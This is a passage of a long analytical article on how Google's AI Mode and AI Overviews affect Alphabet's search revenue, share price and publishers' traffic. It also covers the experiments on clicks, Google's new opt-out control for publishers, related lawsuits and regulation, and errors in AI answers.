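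Neither executive said how much of the slowdown came from AI Mode, but Schindler's ranking of the causes implies a rough limit. Growth fell by 5 points between the second quarter and the third. If currency was the largest cause, AI Mode accounted for at most half of that, or 2.5 points, which is about $1.4 billion in the quarter. The limit could be higher if something else was raising growth at the same time.

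That figure covers only the change since the second quarter. AI Mode was already earning less per query in the spring, so any revenue it cost Google then was missing from the second-quarter figure too. AI Mode's total effect on Google's revenue could therefore be larger than its contribution to the slowdown.

### Clicks and prices

Alphabet left paid clicks and cost per click out of its earnings release but published them the same day in its quarterly report to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports that paid clicks rose 8% and cost per click rose 4%. Together, these increases amount to growth of about 12% (1.08 × 1.04 = 1.123), which matches the growth in revenue.

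Paid clicks rose 8% in the third quarter of 2026 and 11% over the first nine months, so they must have grown by around 12% or 13% in the first half. Cost per click rose 4% in both periods, so it probably grew by close to 4% in the first half too. The third-quarter slowdown was therefore in clicks rather than prices.

This seems inconsistent with Schindler's emphasis on currency, since a weaker euro lowers the dollar price of a click but doesn't change the number of clicks. He may still be right, because he was comparing the third quarter only with the second, and an average for the first half could hide a jump in prices in the spring. Exchange rates may also have offset an increase in what advertisers paid in their own currencies. The agency data on American advertisers did show prices rising faster over the summer.

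Growth in clicks may have slowed because more people were getting their answers from AI Mode without clicking on anything, or because Asian retailers and World Cup sponsors were buying fewer ads. The figures don't distinguish between these causes.

In the third quarter of 2025, paid clicks and cost per click each rose 7%, a figure that also appears in VectorShift's summary of that quarter's earnings call. Clicks were therefore growing slightly faster in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, while cost per click was growing more slowly.

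Alphabet's totals show that users clicked on more ads than ever, though the number of paid clicks per query may have fallen. Landymore wrote that fewer users were seeing Google's ads and clicking on them, but the totals don't support the part about clicks.

The 8% growth in paid clicks includes clicks on ads in Gmail, Google Maps and Google Play, which Alphabet doesn't report separately from clicks on Search. If, hypothetically, those other services accounted for a tenth of all paid clicks and their clicks grew 26%, clicks on Search would have grown only 6%. Outsiders can't tell how large the real gap is, or whether clicks on Search grew faster than the rest.

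### What happened to revenue per query

Revenue rose 12%, so revenue per query fell only if queries grew by more than 12%. Google has not published how fast queries grew, so the table shows the change in revenue per query for several possible growth rates.

| If queries grew by | Revenue per query changed by | Paid clicks per query changed by |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | +3.7% | 0% |
| 12% | 0% | −3.6% |
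| 15% | −2.6% | −6.1% |
| 20% | −6.7% | −10.0% |

The fastest growth in five years is consistent with any of these rows. A higher cost per click raised the average, but Schindler's answer implies that AI Mode lowered it, and only Google knows which effect was stronger.

Lower average revenue per query would not necessarily mean that Google had lost money. In the earlier example, adding 500 noncommercial queries to the original 1,000 cut revenue per query from 3 cents to 2 cents but left total revenue at $30. Whether AI Mode harms Google depends on how many of its queries are new and how many replace searches that used to earn more.

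### How many new queries AI Mode needs

A simple model shows how the two kinds of query balance. Suppose a share m of Google's old queries moves to AI Mode, where each one earns a fraction r of what it used to. Google loses m × (1 − r) of its revenue. Suppose AI Mode also attracts new queries, equal to a share n of the old total, and these earn the same reduced rate. They bring in n × r. Google breaks even when the gain equals the loss:

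n = m × (1 − r) ÷ r

In the invented example, 1,000 queries earn $30, or 3 cents each. If 100 of them move to AI Mode and earn half as much, Google loses $1.50. New AI Mode queries also earn 1.5 cents each, so Google needs 100 of them, or 10% of the old total, to make up the loss. If AI Mode queries earn only a quarter of the old rate, or 0.75 cents each, Google loses $2.25 and needs 300 new queries, or 30% of the old total. Halving the AI Mode rate triples the number of new queries needed because Google loses more on each query that moves and earns less on each new one.

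In terms of AI Mode alone, the same equation gives a break-even point where the share of AI Mode queries that Google would not otherwise have received equals 1 − r. That share is half if AI Mode earns half the ordinary rate, and three-quarters if it earns a quarter of that rate.

This lets us test another claim Schindler made to investors on the call, that "the majority of AI Mode queries are incremental". Slashdot's *Google Struggling to Make AI Mode Searches Pay* (2026) reproduced the quote from The Register. If he is right, AI Mode adds to Google's revenue as long as its queries earn at least half the ordinary rate.

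But he had also said that AI Mode weighed on revenue growth. If he meant that Search would have earned more without AI Mode, both statements can be true only if AI Mode queries earn less than half the ordinary rate. If he meant only that revenue grew more slowly than queries, AI Mode queries could earn well over half that rate. The second meaning fits the analyst's question better. The claim about a majority also depends on how Google counts follow-up questions, since a majority is much easier to reach if each follow-up counts as a new query.

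The model covers only revenue, but AI answers also cost more to produce. By the rough estimates given earlier, an ordinary search costs a fifth of a cent and an AI answer costs half a cent. After those costs, Google keeps 2.8 cents from an ordinary query in the example and 1 cent from an AI Mode query that earns half as much revenue.

| AI Mode earns, per query | New queries needed to keep revenue level | New queries needed to keep profit level |
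|---|---|---|
| 75% of the ordinary rate | 33 | 60 |
| 50% | 100 | 180 |
| 25% | 300 | 1,020 |

These numbers are per 100 queries that move to AI Mode. The cost estimates are old and uncertain, so only the pattern matters. Once AI Mode's earnings per query fall close to the cost of an answer, no realistic number of new queries will make up for the lost earnings on those that move.

The real problem may be milder than the table suggests, because the model assumes that the queries that move to AI Mode are worth as much as the average query. If people mostly use AI Mode for questions such as how long grout takes to dry, Google loses only the cost of the answers, since those queries never earned any search advertising revenue. The problem could also be worse than the table suggests, if shoppers turn out to like AI Mode for choosing expensive things.

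The model also assumes that the 100 queries would have stayed on Google's results page. Suppose that without AI Mode, 40 of them would have gone to ChatGPT and earned Google nothing. If AI Mode queries earn half the ordinary rate, Google then needs only 20 new queries, instead of 100, to match the revenue it would have earned without AI Mode. Keeping queries that would otherwise go to ChatGPT is the strongest financial argument for AI Mode, but Google hasn't published an estimate of how many users it would have lost.

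### Why search fell below half of revenue

The "Search and other" category made up 49.7% of Alphabet's revenue in the quarter, down from 55% a year earlier. Landymore, citing The New York Times, reported that search advertising had fallen below half of revenue for the first time. The main reason was the growth of Google Cloud, whose revenue rose 103%, Xinhua reported.

| Revenue, billions of dollars | Third quarter of 2025 | Third quarter of 2026 | Growth |
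|---|---|---|---|
| Search and other | 56.57 | 63.35 | 12% |
| Google Cloud | about 15.1 | 30.71 | 103% |
| Everything else | about 30.7 | 33.52 | 9% |
| Total | 102.35 | 127.58 | 25% |

Search brought in $6.8 billion more than a year earlier, and Cloud brought in $15.6 billion more. Search grew more slowly than the company as a whole, so its share of total revenue fell.

Alphabet passed this milestone a little sooner because search growth slowed. If search revenue had grown 17% again, it would have made up just under 51% of the total, so most of the decline from 55% would still have happened.

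Google's advertising, including YouTube and the ads it sells on other companies' sites and apps, fell from 72% to 64% of Alphabet's revenue, according to Abu-Fadel. Alphabet is becoming less dependent on ads, mostly because Cloud has become a second major business, not because advertising has shrunk. Cloud's operating income more than tripled to $11.12 billion, out of $40.58 billion for the whole company.

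That makes it easier for Alphabet to tolerate a few years of weaker earnings from AI Mode. The search business is still important, because Cloud needs far more spending on data centers for each dollar it brings in.

### The fall in Alphabet's shares

Alphabet's shares closed at $324.89 on October 28, before the results came out, and fell about 10% in trading that evening. They closed at $283.82 on October 29, down 12.6%, on what Rijo described as their worst day since the company began trading in 2004. The fall took about $482 billion off Alphabet's market value, more than three times the loss caused by the news about Safari searches in 2025.

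Many headlines blamed AI Mode, but investors had several other disappointments to react to that evening:

- Search and other revenue was $1.5 billion below the average forecast.
- Capital spending, mostly on servers and data centers, reached $51.4 billion in three months. That is about $205 billion a year at the same rate.
- Free cash flow, the cash left from operations after capital spending, was negative by $9.1 billion.
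- Alphabet lost $8.7 billion on its investments in other companies, after gaining $10.7 billion a year earlier.
- Earnings were $2.12 a share. TechSpot's *Alphabet shares plunge over 10% as Google's AI search struggles* (2026) put the forecast at around $3.01.

The investment loss is the least convincing explanation for the fall in the shares, because a loss of $8.7 billion is far too small to justify taking $482 billion off Alphabet's value. The Hebrew-language report *הכנסות גוגל זינקו ב-25%, אבל המניה צנחה ב-10%* (מנדזיצקי, 2026) linked the loss to Alphabet's stake in the rocket company SpaceX. It came to about 70 cents a share before tax, which explains most of the difference between $2.12 and $3.01 a share. It also explains why net income fell 24% while operating income, which excludes investment gains and losses, rose 30%.

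The spending better explains the evening's fall. Alphabet's operations brought in about $42 billion of cash in the quarter, and the company spent $9 billion more than that on equipment and buildings. 东方财富网's *谷歌Q3营收1276亿美元 AI烧钱更猛了 现金流亮红灯* (2026) attributed the fall to revenue, adjusted earnings and free cash flow all missing forecasts, and to capital spending that was still set to rise. Alphabet also has future bills to pay whether or not AI Mode succeeds at selling ads. Its quarterly report listed $924.4 billion of purchase commitments, for things such as chips, servers and electricity, and $130.5 billion of leases on data centers and energy that had not yet started.

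Much of this equipment serves Cloud customers, who had signed contracts for future work. Alphabet reported a revenue backlog of $567.7 billion. Some of the spending could therefore pay off even if AI Mode never does.

A search shortfall of $1.5 billion a quarter comes to $6 billion a year, about an eightieth of the market value that Alphabet lost. But share prices depend on many years of expected growth. If investors had been counting on search revenue growing 17% a year and now expected 12%, their forecast for revenue in five years would fall by about 20%. That could lower the share price a lot even if the quarter itself was not bad.

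The explanations also reinforce one another. Search advertising helps pay for the data centers, so slower growth in search matters more when Alphabet is already spending more cash than it takes in. The same slowdown would have looked less alarming two years earlier, when the company had plenty of cash to spare. The price movement can show only that investors disliked the results as a whole. Share prices between the release of the results and Schindler's answer on the call would better show how much his answer added to the fall.

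### A temporary gap or a lasting loss

Schindler's case for a temporary gap rests partly on how little advertising AI Mode carried during the quarter. Google had been testing ads there only in the United States, The Register reported, and announced an expansion to other countries on the same day as the results. In an invented example, half of AI Mode's queries come from the United States and earn 60% of the ordinary rate, while the other half come from countries without ads and earn nothing, so the average is 30%. If ads raise the rate for queries from the other countries to 40%, the average rises to 50%, and the share of AI Mode queries that must be incremental for Google to break even falls from 70% to 50%.

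In the United States, Google was adding "multi-turn ads", which can appear as a conversation goes on. Someone who starts with a general question about dishwashers may not interest an advertiser until the fourth message.

Schindler also said that many AI Mode queries were "upper funnel", an advertising term for the early stage of a purchase, when people are still finding out what they want. He presented this as an opportunity to reach "new, high-value commercial intent". Ehsan pointed out that early questions usually lead to fewer direct sales, so advertisers may pay less until Google can show that the ads work. In the earlier example, a click was worth up to $2 to a shop that made a sale from one click in 50. If an ad beside an early question leads to a sale from only one click in 200, each click is worth up to 50 cents to the same shop.

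Low earnings on early questions may understate what AI Mode brings in. Someone could spend a week researching dishwashers in AI Mode and then click on an ad on an ordinary results page. Google would record the money under ordinary search, although the research in AI Mode may have kept the person on Google. AI Mode could also reduce ad revenue without the accounts showing it, if it narrows the choice to one model and the person buys that model without clicking on an ad.

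The case for a lasting loss is that AI Mode is the only cause Schindler listed that isn't temporary. Forrester made this point in *Google Search Queries Hit A 5-Year High, And Search Revenue Didn’t Follow* (2026), and added that AI Mode's use was growing faster than its revenue. Exchange rates, customs rules and the World Cup will stop affecting the yearly comparison within about a year, but AI Mode will continue to affect it if people keep moving to it.

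Thomas Monteiro, an analyst at Investing.com, made a broader version of this argument to The New York Times. He said Google was trying to turn the best business in the world into one without the same advantages, and that this was "a lot harder than Google's management thought it would be". He was probably right about the advantages, since more ads in AI Mode won't make users need to click on something again.

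Google's best precedent is AI Overviews, which it says came to earn about as much as ordinary search. That was a real achievement if the company measured it correctly, but the summaries appear at the top of a results page that keeps its usual ad slots. AI Mode removes most of that page, so the success of AI Overviews is weak evidence that AI Mode can close the gap completely.

Revenue per query can keep falling for a while even as AI Mode narrows its gap with ordinary search, if AI Mode's share of queries is also growing. Suppose AI Mode handles 10% of queries and earns half the ordinary rate on each. The average across all queries is then 95% of the ordinary rate. If a year later AI Mode earns 70% of the ordinary rate but handles 30% of queries, the average falls to 91%. Google could therefore be making steady progress with its ads and still report disappointing figures, and a skeptic could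 not easily tell this from failure.

Part of the gap looks temporary, because AI Mode had no ads in much of the world and Google can fix that fairly quickly. The part caused by people no longer needing to click is likely to last, though Google can make up for it with higher prices per click or with queries it would not otherwise have had.

Shortly after the results, some people took one screenshot as a sign that Google was backing away from AI Mode, though it was very weak evidence. A user named Len Raleigh posted it on October 30, and it showed the search bar in Chrome without its AI Mode button. He said it was a test and that he still had AI Mode on other machines. According to Rijo, Search Engine Roundtable could not reproduce what he saw and Google did not comment, but NewsBytes repeated the story as fact. Google had also been moving the button around for more than a year, and it put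 ads into AI Mode in 10 more countries that same week.

The fourth-quarter results will be a better test, though Google faces an even harder comparison because Search revenue grew 17% in the fourth quarter of 2025, according to Pichai. Growth of about 10% would keep the two-year rate at the third quarter's 28%, so growth could appear to slow again even if nothing had got worse. Growth of 12% would bring the two-year rate back to 31%. Growth well below 10% would be hard to attribute to the comparison, and by then the World Cup could not explain it either.

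## Publishers' lost visits and their power to refuse

Google writes its AI answers from other people's pages, and it has traditionally sent the owners visitors in return. If the answers replace the visits, Google could eventually run short of good pages. Suppose a website about swimming pools earns its money from advertising. Someone asks Google why their pool has turned green, reads the answer there and never opens the site. After enough lost visits, the owner stops paying for new articles or withholds them from Google, and later answers about pools rely on older or poorer material.

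The evidence gets weaker at each step from lost visits to worse answers. Randomized experiments show that AI answers reduce visits. Publishers have reported lost income and job cuts, but AI is only one likely cause. There is little evidence that they now write less or withhold more because of AI answers, and it is still conjecture that Google's answers will get worse.

### Experiments on clicks

*Research Shows Google AI Mode Sends Less Clicks* (Montti, 2026) reported in September 2026 on a study of more than 1,000 users that found fewer clicks and a poorer experience in AI Mode. The description fits an experiment that Stephanie Wang and four co-authors published on August 18, summarized in *Examining New Research* (Lazuk, 2026). It followed 1,100 people using Google in their everyday browsing. The researchers removed AI Overviews and AI Mode for some of them and gave others only AI Mode,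 for a week according to *Studie* (Dobler, 2026).

The share of searches that led to an outside website fell by 18.8 percentage points in AI Mode. News sites, Reddit and Wikipedia all received fewer clicks. Removing the AI features raised the share by 8.8 points.

*Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) describes a similar experiment on 1,065 American adults in January and February 2026. Participants kept a Chrome extension on their computers for two weeks. For one randomly chosen group, the extension deleted every AI Overview and moved the links up to fill the gap. It sent a second group to AI Mode for every search and left Google unchanged for a third. Over 95% of people in the first and third groups noticed no change or were unsure, so few can have changed their behavior to suit the researchers.

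AI Overviews came up on about two-fifths of searches in an experiment where an extension deleted them for one of two groups. On those searches, the summaries cut clicks to outside websites by about 40%, from 0.62 per search to 0.37, according to the revised results in Radsch (2026), *No Cure Without Evidence?*. The two groups clicked about equally often on the other searches, where the extension had nothing to delete, which is good evidence that the summaries caused the difference. Links inside the summaries supplied only 7% or 8% of the clicks.

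Nearly all of the lost clicks were due to summaries at the top of the page, where Google put more than four-fifths of them. Summaries lower down did not affect clicks. But Google may place summaries lower for different kinds of questions, so moving them all down might not restore the clicks.

Users clicked on ads about 0.02 times per search, with or without a summary. Ad clicks are too rare for a sample of this size to reveal a small change, but the result fits Schindler's claim that searches with AI Overviews earned about as much as other searches. So websites lost visits from these searches, while Google's income from them seems to have held up.

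Before these experiments, the best-known evidence came from the Pew Research Center. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, analyzed 68,879 queries that 900 American adults made in March 2025. When a page had an AI Overview, people clicked an ordinary result on 8% of visits and a source cited in the overview on about 1%. When it had none, they clicked an ordinary result on 15% of visits.

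Google disputed Pew's methods. The researchers had accounted for the length and form of each query and for each person's habits, but Google may show summaries mostly for questions people would have settled without a click anyway. The researchers also collected the results pages in April, so some pages may have included a summary that the person searching in March never saw. The later experiments avoid both problems and still found a large drop.

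| | Chapekis and colleagues | Agarwal and Sen | Wang and co-authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 900 | 1,065 | 1,100 |
| Random assignment | No | Yes | Yes |
| Searches leading to a website, with and without an AI Overview | 8% and 15% | 27% and 46% | Not compared |
| Effect of removing AI features, across all searches | Not tested | +10 points | +8.8 points |
| Effect of using only AI Mode | Not tested | −10 points | −18.8 points |

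The two experiments produced very similar results for removing AI features but not for AI Mode. Agarwal and Sen counted a whole AI Mode conversation as one search, so each counted search had several chances to produce a click. Many people in their AI Mode group also dropped out or installed another extension to get the ordinary results back, and those who stayed may have been unusual. For that reason, Agarwal and Sen treat their AI Mode figures as exploratory.

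### What the participants thought of the results

Google says that people are more satisfied with Search when it has AI features. Agarwal and Sen found no sign of this for AI Overviews. People rated their satisfaction, the quality of the information and how easily they found it at about 4 out of 5 on average, both with and without the summaries. In the AI Mode group, the averages were about 3, even though many of the people who disliked AI Mode most had probably dropped out.

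Wang and her co-authors also found that AI Mode lowered satisfaction and trust, and that people felt less in control of their searches. Some complained that it was hard to reach a particular website. The share of people using a rival search engine such as Bing or DuckDuckGo rose by 11.2 percentage points, which should worry Google most because it built AI Mode partly to stop people from leaving.

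Both experiments made people use AI Mode for every search, including searches for a bank's login page, where a written answer gets in the way. Outside the experiments, people can choose when to use AI Mode, and those who do may like it. 9to5Google cited a survey by the research firm Creative Strategies in which 66% of respondents found AI Mode more helpful than traditional search. Google therefore has good reason to keep an ordinary results page as the first screen, as it did in May.

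The result for AI Overviews is harder for Google to dismiss, because participants saw them under normal conditions. But participants may not report a small convenience in a survey. People with the summaries opened about one website fewer for every four searches that had a summary. If that saved them half a minute each time, they might not have remembered it two weeks later. They may therefore have benefited from the summaries even though the experiment shows that people did not miss them.

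### Fewer clicks per search and fewer visits in total

In Agarwal and Sen's April draft, people who saw AI Overviews averaged about 51 visits from Google to outside websites over two weeks, and people who didn't averaged about 60. The summaries therefore cut total visits by about 15%, much less than the 40% drop on searches where they appeared. Total visits will fall further if Google shows the summaries more often.

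Extra searches could make up for some of this. If summaries increase the number of queries that show them by 10%, as Reid's experiment suggested, and the extra searches lead to clicks at the same rate as the rest, 1,000 searches become 1,100 and clicks to websites fall from 620 to about 407. Websites would still lose about a third of their visits from these queries. Searches would have to rise by about two-thirds to keep visits level.

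Agarwal and Sen reported no significant effect on the number of searches. Radsch presented this as a problem for Google's claims, but it is weak evidence against them. People without the summaries made about 5 fewer searches than people with them, who averaged 98. The margin of error runs from roughly 22 fewer to 12 more, a range that easily includes Reid's 10%.

Results for all of Google don't show the effect on individual sites. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan studied Wikipedia in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026), comparing English articles with their counterparts in other languages around the time Google introduced AI Overviews in the United States. The summaries reduced traffic to the English articles by about 15%, according to *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026). Growing use of ChatGPT among English speakers, or some other change in the same months, could also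 have affected English articles more than the others.

Google said in 2025 that the volume of clicks it sent was stable, which could be true even if the experiments are right. The experiments compare Google with and without AI answers at the same moment, while a site owner compares this year's visits with last year's. If searches grow fast enough, a site can get as many visits as a year ago and still have fewer than it would have had without AI answers.

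Outside estimates suggest that many sites lost visits from search. Similarweb, a company that tracks web traffic, estimated that visits from search engines worldwide fell about 15% in the year to June 2025, according to The Economist, as cited by 9to5Google. Google replied that it had seen no "dramatic decline" in clicks, but published no data. Figures from Chartbeat, which measures readership for publishers, show a bigger drop. AllMind's *Google Search referrals to the web have plummeted* reports that publishers' visits from Google Search fell 34% in a year, with small publishers losing 60% and large ones 22%. Publishers' total traffic fell only 6% between 2024 and 2025, because most readers arrived some other way.

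### From lost visits to worse answers

A modest loss of visits can make a site with thin margins unprofitable. Suppose the pool site gets 500,000 visits a month, 300,000 of them from Google, and earns $20 per thousand visits. Its monthly revenue is $10,000 and its costs are $9,500. If visits from Google fall by 15%, the site loses 45,000 visits and $900 in revenue. Its $500 profit becomes a $400 loss, and the obvious way to cut costs is to commission fewer articles.

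Some real publishers have made cuts of this kind. Business Insider's traffic from search fell 55% between April 2022 and April 2025, and it cut 21% of its staff, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks*. Vox Media began selling parts of its business in May 2026 and blamed the "decimation of search traffic". These cases show that losing search traffic hurts publishers, but not how much of the loss came from AI answers. Google launched AI Overviews in May 2024, about two years into Business Insider's decline.

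It is harder to establish whether publishers are writing less for Google to use. Staff cuts suggest they are, but a smaller newsroom might drop only articles that duplicated other publishers' coverage. Publishers could also keep writing but put more of their work behind a paywall, or refuse to let Google use it in AI answers. In a later article, Agarwal and Sen suggest that sites such as Reddit may have hesitated to renew licensing deals with Google because they don't want to depend on it for income.

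If good pages did become scarcer, the damage would probably appear first in subjects that change. A 2019 article on how long grout takes to dry is still useful, but someone has to test next year's dishwashers before an AI answer can compare them. Product reviews matter to Google because they help it answer searches that advertisers pay for. Google's plan for 2027 also depends on expert material that the company has struggled to get.

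Timing and competition weaken Google's incentive to prevent this. AI answers help Google now, while it is trying to keep users from moving to ChatGPT. The harm would come years later, and OpenAI would share it, since ChatGPT also relies on the web. If Google held back and OpenAI did not, publishers might still lose many of the same visits.

### Google's reply

Google says that its AI features send billions of clicks a week to websites. AI Overviews alone had more than 2.5 billion monthly users by June 2026. If "billions" means three billion, that is little more than one click per user per week. The figure also doesn't show how many clicks the same people would have made without the AI features, which is what matters to publishers.

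Google's older claim concerned all of Search. *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks* reported billions of clicks a day and conceded that some sites were losing traffic while others, including forums, podcasts and in-depth reviews, were gaining it. This may well have been true of Search as a whole in 2025, but Wang and her co-authors found that AI Mode reduced clicks even to Reddit, the best-known forum.

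The claim about quality is easier to test, because people who arrive better informed after reading a summary should stay longer on the page and be less likely to leave immediately. Agarwal and Sen measured both and found no difference between people who saw AI Overviews and people who didn't. Advertising income depends heavily on these measures, but a shop might care more about sales, which Agarwal and Sen did not report.

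Google also pays some publishers. Google's *Supporting the web with new features and partnerships* says the company has made commercial deals in recent years with more than 3,000 "publications, platforms and content providers" in over 50 countries. Not all of these partners are news publishers, and the payments cover such things as the right to display more of a partner's material. Lichtenberg reported that Google's paid pilot for AI features in news included more than 400 publications by December 2026.

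Neither count includes the amounts paid. Ponsford (2025), in *Google announces AI deals with publishers*, noted that the deals announced in December 2025 did not mention licensing, unlike those that OpenAI and Microsoft had signed. Most of Google's earlier payments to publishers came through Google News Showcase, which had distributed at least $1 billion since 2020. That is roughly $200 million a year over about five years, less than 0.1% of Google's "Search and other" revenue in 2025. The newer deals may pay more, but the pool site almost certainly doesn't have one.

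Fox said in December that the best response to a news question is often to send the reader to a website for "deep reporting", and that Google doesn't show an AI answer for every query. He also said Google had "teams and teams" working to keep links visible. More visible links might help, but the starting point is very low if only 8% of clicks come from the summaries.

### The opt-out switch

Until 2026, a site could not leave AI Overviews without damaging its ordinary listings. A "nosnippet" instruction kept the site's text out of the summaries but also removed the short description under its link. Another control, Google-Extended, let a site refuse some uses of its pages in training Google's AI models but did not affect whether the site appeared in AI Overviews or AI Mode.

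In January 2026, Google said it was exploring a separate opt-out, but warned in *Our approach to website controls for Search AI features* that any new control had to avoid "breaking Search". On June 3, it announced the opt-out in *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners*. The same day, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) made such a control compulsory in the United Kingdom. Google began testing it with some British site owners and planned to offer it worldwide.

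The control is a switch in Search Console, Google's free service for site owners. Sites are included unless they opt out. Search Engine Journal's *What Opting Out Of Google's AI Search Features Means Now* explains that a site should disappear from AI Overviews, AI Mode and the AI features in Discover within about a week of opting out. Google promises not to lower the site's ranking in ordinary results. A separate control, Google-Extended, still governs AI training, so a publisher who wants to refuse both uses has to set both controls.

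A site that opts out loses its links in the AI answers and any visits they bring. Some sites may lose more than the 8% average suggests. *Google's AI Features Sent One Site An Estimated 21% Of Its Clicks* (Southern, 2026) described a site that opted out to see what would happen, though a single site is a poor guide to others. AI features had been supplying an estimated fifth or so of its clicks from Google, but its ordinary listings may have gained some clicks after it left, so the net loss was probably smaller.

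Google sometimes puts Top Stories, a row of news links, inside an AI Overview. NewzDash, which sells tracking data to publishers, found this on 15.5% of the American trending-news results it tracked that had Top Stories. Its founder, John Shehata, thinks a news site that opts out will also disappear from the row in those cases, but Google had not confirmed this when Search Engine Journal published its report.

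The switch also covers a whole site, so a newspaper can't leave its recipes in AI answers while withholding its investigations. PPC Land's *UK regulator forces Google to give publishers AI opt out rights today* reported that Google told the CMA it could offer page-level control but needed nine months to build it, which makes that control due in March 2027.

Site owners have had to decide without knowing what they would lose. Google's *Introducing Search Generative AI performance reports in Search Console* (2026) describes a report that counts how often a site's pages appear in AI features. At launch, the report did not count clicks or distinguish AI Overviews from AI Mode. For example, the pool site could learn that it had appeared in 50,000 AI answers, but not whether those answers brought it 50 visits or 5,000.

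### Refusing alone and refusing together

Opting out removes a site from the AI answer, but the answer usually still appears. Google can write about green pools, for example, from hundreds of other pages, and people who read that answer still won't need to visit the site that opted out.

Suppose ten equally popular sites write about green pools, and people make 1,000 searches about them. Based on Agarwal and Sen's averages, the sites would share 620 clicks without an AI Overview and 370 with one, of which 30 would come from links in the summary and 340 from ordinary listings. Assume also that Google can write the summary as long as at least one site lets it.

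| What the sites do | Clicks for each site that refuses | Clicks for each site that stays |
|---|---|---|
| All stay | – | 37 |
| One refuses | 34 | 37 |
| Nine refuse | 34 | 64 |
| All refuse | 62 | – |

If all ten sites refused together, each would go from 37 clicks to 62. But a site that refuses alone drops to 34. Even when the other nine have refused, the last one does slightly better by staying, because it gets every click from the summary. In this prisoner's dilemma, each site does better by staying whatever the others do, so all ten stay and get 37 clicks each.

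The last site's decision is close. If summary links supply 7% of clicks, as Radsch reported, instead of 8%, that site would get about 60 clicks by staying and would do better to refuse. But Google could make up the difference with a small payment to that one site. On the real web, every site would rarely refuse, because most subjects have thousands of sites covering them, and some of those, such as government websites, don't depend on advertising.

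A large group of publishers could still hurt Google even if others didn't join. Google is supposed to show an AI Overview only when it has "high confidence" in the quality of the answer, so losing its best sources should make summaries both rarer and worse. Both effects would weaken Google's defense against ChatGPT, provided publishers also refused OpenAI. Agarwal and Sen take the possibility of worse answers seriously, but describe it as a conjecture by researchers.

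Publishers have the most power when nobody else has the same material. A magazine that tests 40 dishwashers in its own laboratory can withhold results that Google would struggle to replace. A newspaper with an exclusive story has less power, because other sites will rewrite the story within hours and some of them will still let Google use their articles in AI answers.

The CMA said in its announcement that the new tools, which let publishers refuse, would put them "in a stronger position to negotiate content deals with Google". That seems right for the magazine with the laboratory, but Google has no reason to pay the pool site for something it can get free from a competitor.

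Several critics think the opt-out will achieve little. Before the CMA's decision, competition-law researchers Spencer Cohen and Todd Davies argued that the opt-out would be ineffective because it would neither protect publishers' business models nor give them a meaningful choice. (Davies was an engineer at Google until 2022.) Rahul Jain, whose company helps brands appear in AI answers, said opting out would hurt most publishers more than it helped. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but the first two rows of the table support his claim.

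Agarwal and Sen suggest making the links in AI answers more prominent or paying publishers for their material. Payment would replace some lost advertising income, but publishers would still lose the chance to turn visitors into regular readers or subscribers. It could also favor large publishers, which can bargain for themselves, and leave small ones without visits or payment.

### The lawsuits

Publishers have also gone to court. Chegg, an online education company, sued Google in the United States in February 2025, and Penske Media, which owns Rolling Stone, followed in September. The companies argue that Google used its search monopoly to make them supply content for AI answers as a condition of appearing in Search. Antitrust proceedings involving harm to publishers were still under way in May 2026, according to *Measuring Google AI Overviews*.

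The new switch probably weakens that argument for the future, since a site can now leave AI answers without leaving Search. The switch doesn't help Google for 2024 to mid-2026, when sites had no such choice. The experiments give the plaintiffs better evidence that AI answers took their visits, but Agarwal and Sen say their results don't establish an antitrust violation.

In his 2025 ruling on remedies in the search case, Judge Mehta declined to give publishers an opt-out because none of them had testified. "There can be no cure without evidence to support it", he wrote. Both large experiments, which might have helped the publishers' case, came out the following year.

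Reddit's shareholders sued the company after it lost traffic, alleging that it had played down the effect of Google's changes, including AI Overviews, on its business.

### Britain, the European Union and other regulators

Britain has gone furthest. The CMA had already designated Google as having "strategic market status" in search, which allows it to impose specific rules on Google without first proving a breach of competition law. Besides the opt-out, the CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026) requires Google to explain how it uses publishers' material in AI features and to attribute that material properly. Google must also report on its compliance every six months during the first year.

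The order also requires Google to tell publishers how many clicks they get from AI features. Google must start reporting clicks from AI Overviews by users in Britain on December 3, 2026, according to *Google muss ab 3. Dezember Klicks aus AI Overviews in Großbritannien ausweisen* (Dobler, 2026). A month before the deadline, Google said it had nothing to announce about adding more AI data to Search Console (Southern, 2026, *Google Says No AI Click Reporting News Yet, Ahead Of UK Deadline*). The data would let a British publisher estimate how many clicks it would lose by opting out, but not how many visits it had already lost to AI answers, because lost visits never appear in a site's records.

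The European Commission opened a formal antitrust investigation in December 2025 into Google's use of publishers' material in AI answers. This is separate from its order that Google share search data with rivals. On November 20, 2026, Radsch still listed the Commission, along with Brazilian and Indian authorities, among those examining the issue. She works for the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, and wants regulators to do more than let publishers opt out one at a time.

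One stronger rule would require Google to get a site's permission before using its pages in AI answers. Under Britain's rule, a site that does nothing stays in those answers. If Google needed permission, all ten pool sites would start outside the AI answer with 62 clicks each, and Google would have to persuade at least one to join. In the table, the first site to agree would get 64 clicks, so Google might not have to pay it much.

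## Wrong answers and users who want links

Publishers can now keep their pages out of AI answers, but readers have no similar way to opt out. This matters most when an answer is wrong. When one of ten links led to a page with a mistake, the website was responsible for it, and the reader could see nine other titles. Google's own model writes the AI answer, and the reader gets only one version.

In late 2025 Stephen Punwasi, a data analyst in Toronto, asked Google when the wrestler Hulk Hogan died. The AI Overview read, "There are no credible reports of Hulk Hogan being deceased." He noticed the error because a newspaper headline about Hogan's death appeared directly below it, according to The Star's *How accurate are Google’s AI overviews?* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article. In AI Mode he might not have seen the headline.

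A list of links also helps readers judge a source before they believe it, because a low-quality website often looks low-quality. Thomas Germain, a BBC technology reporter, said in On Point's *Is Google's new AI search killing the internet?* that AI presents wrong information in the same confident tone as facts, sometimes in the middle of an accurate paragraph.

### How the errors arise

Sometimes the model finds the right page but gets its contents wrong. Asked when the cellist Yo-Yo Ma joined the Classical Music Hall of Fame, Google linked to the organization's website, which listed him, but answered that there was no record of his induction. Another AI Overview described Artemis II as orbiting the Moon, although the overview's sources explained that the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without entering orbit.

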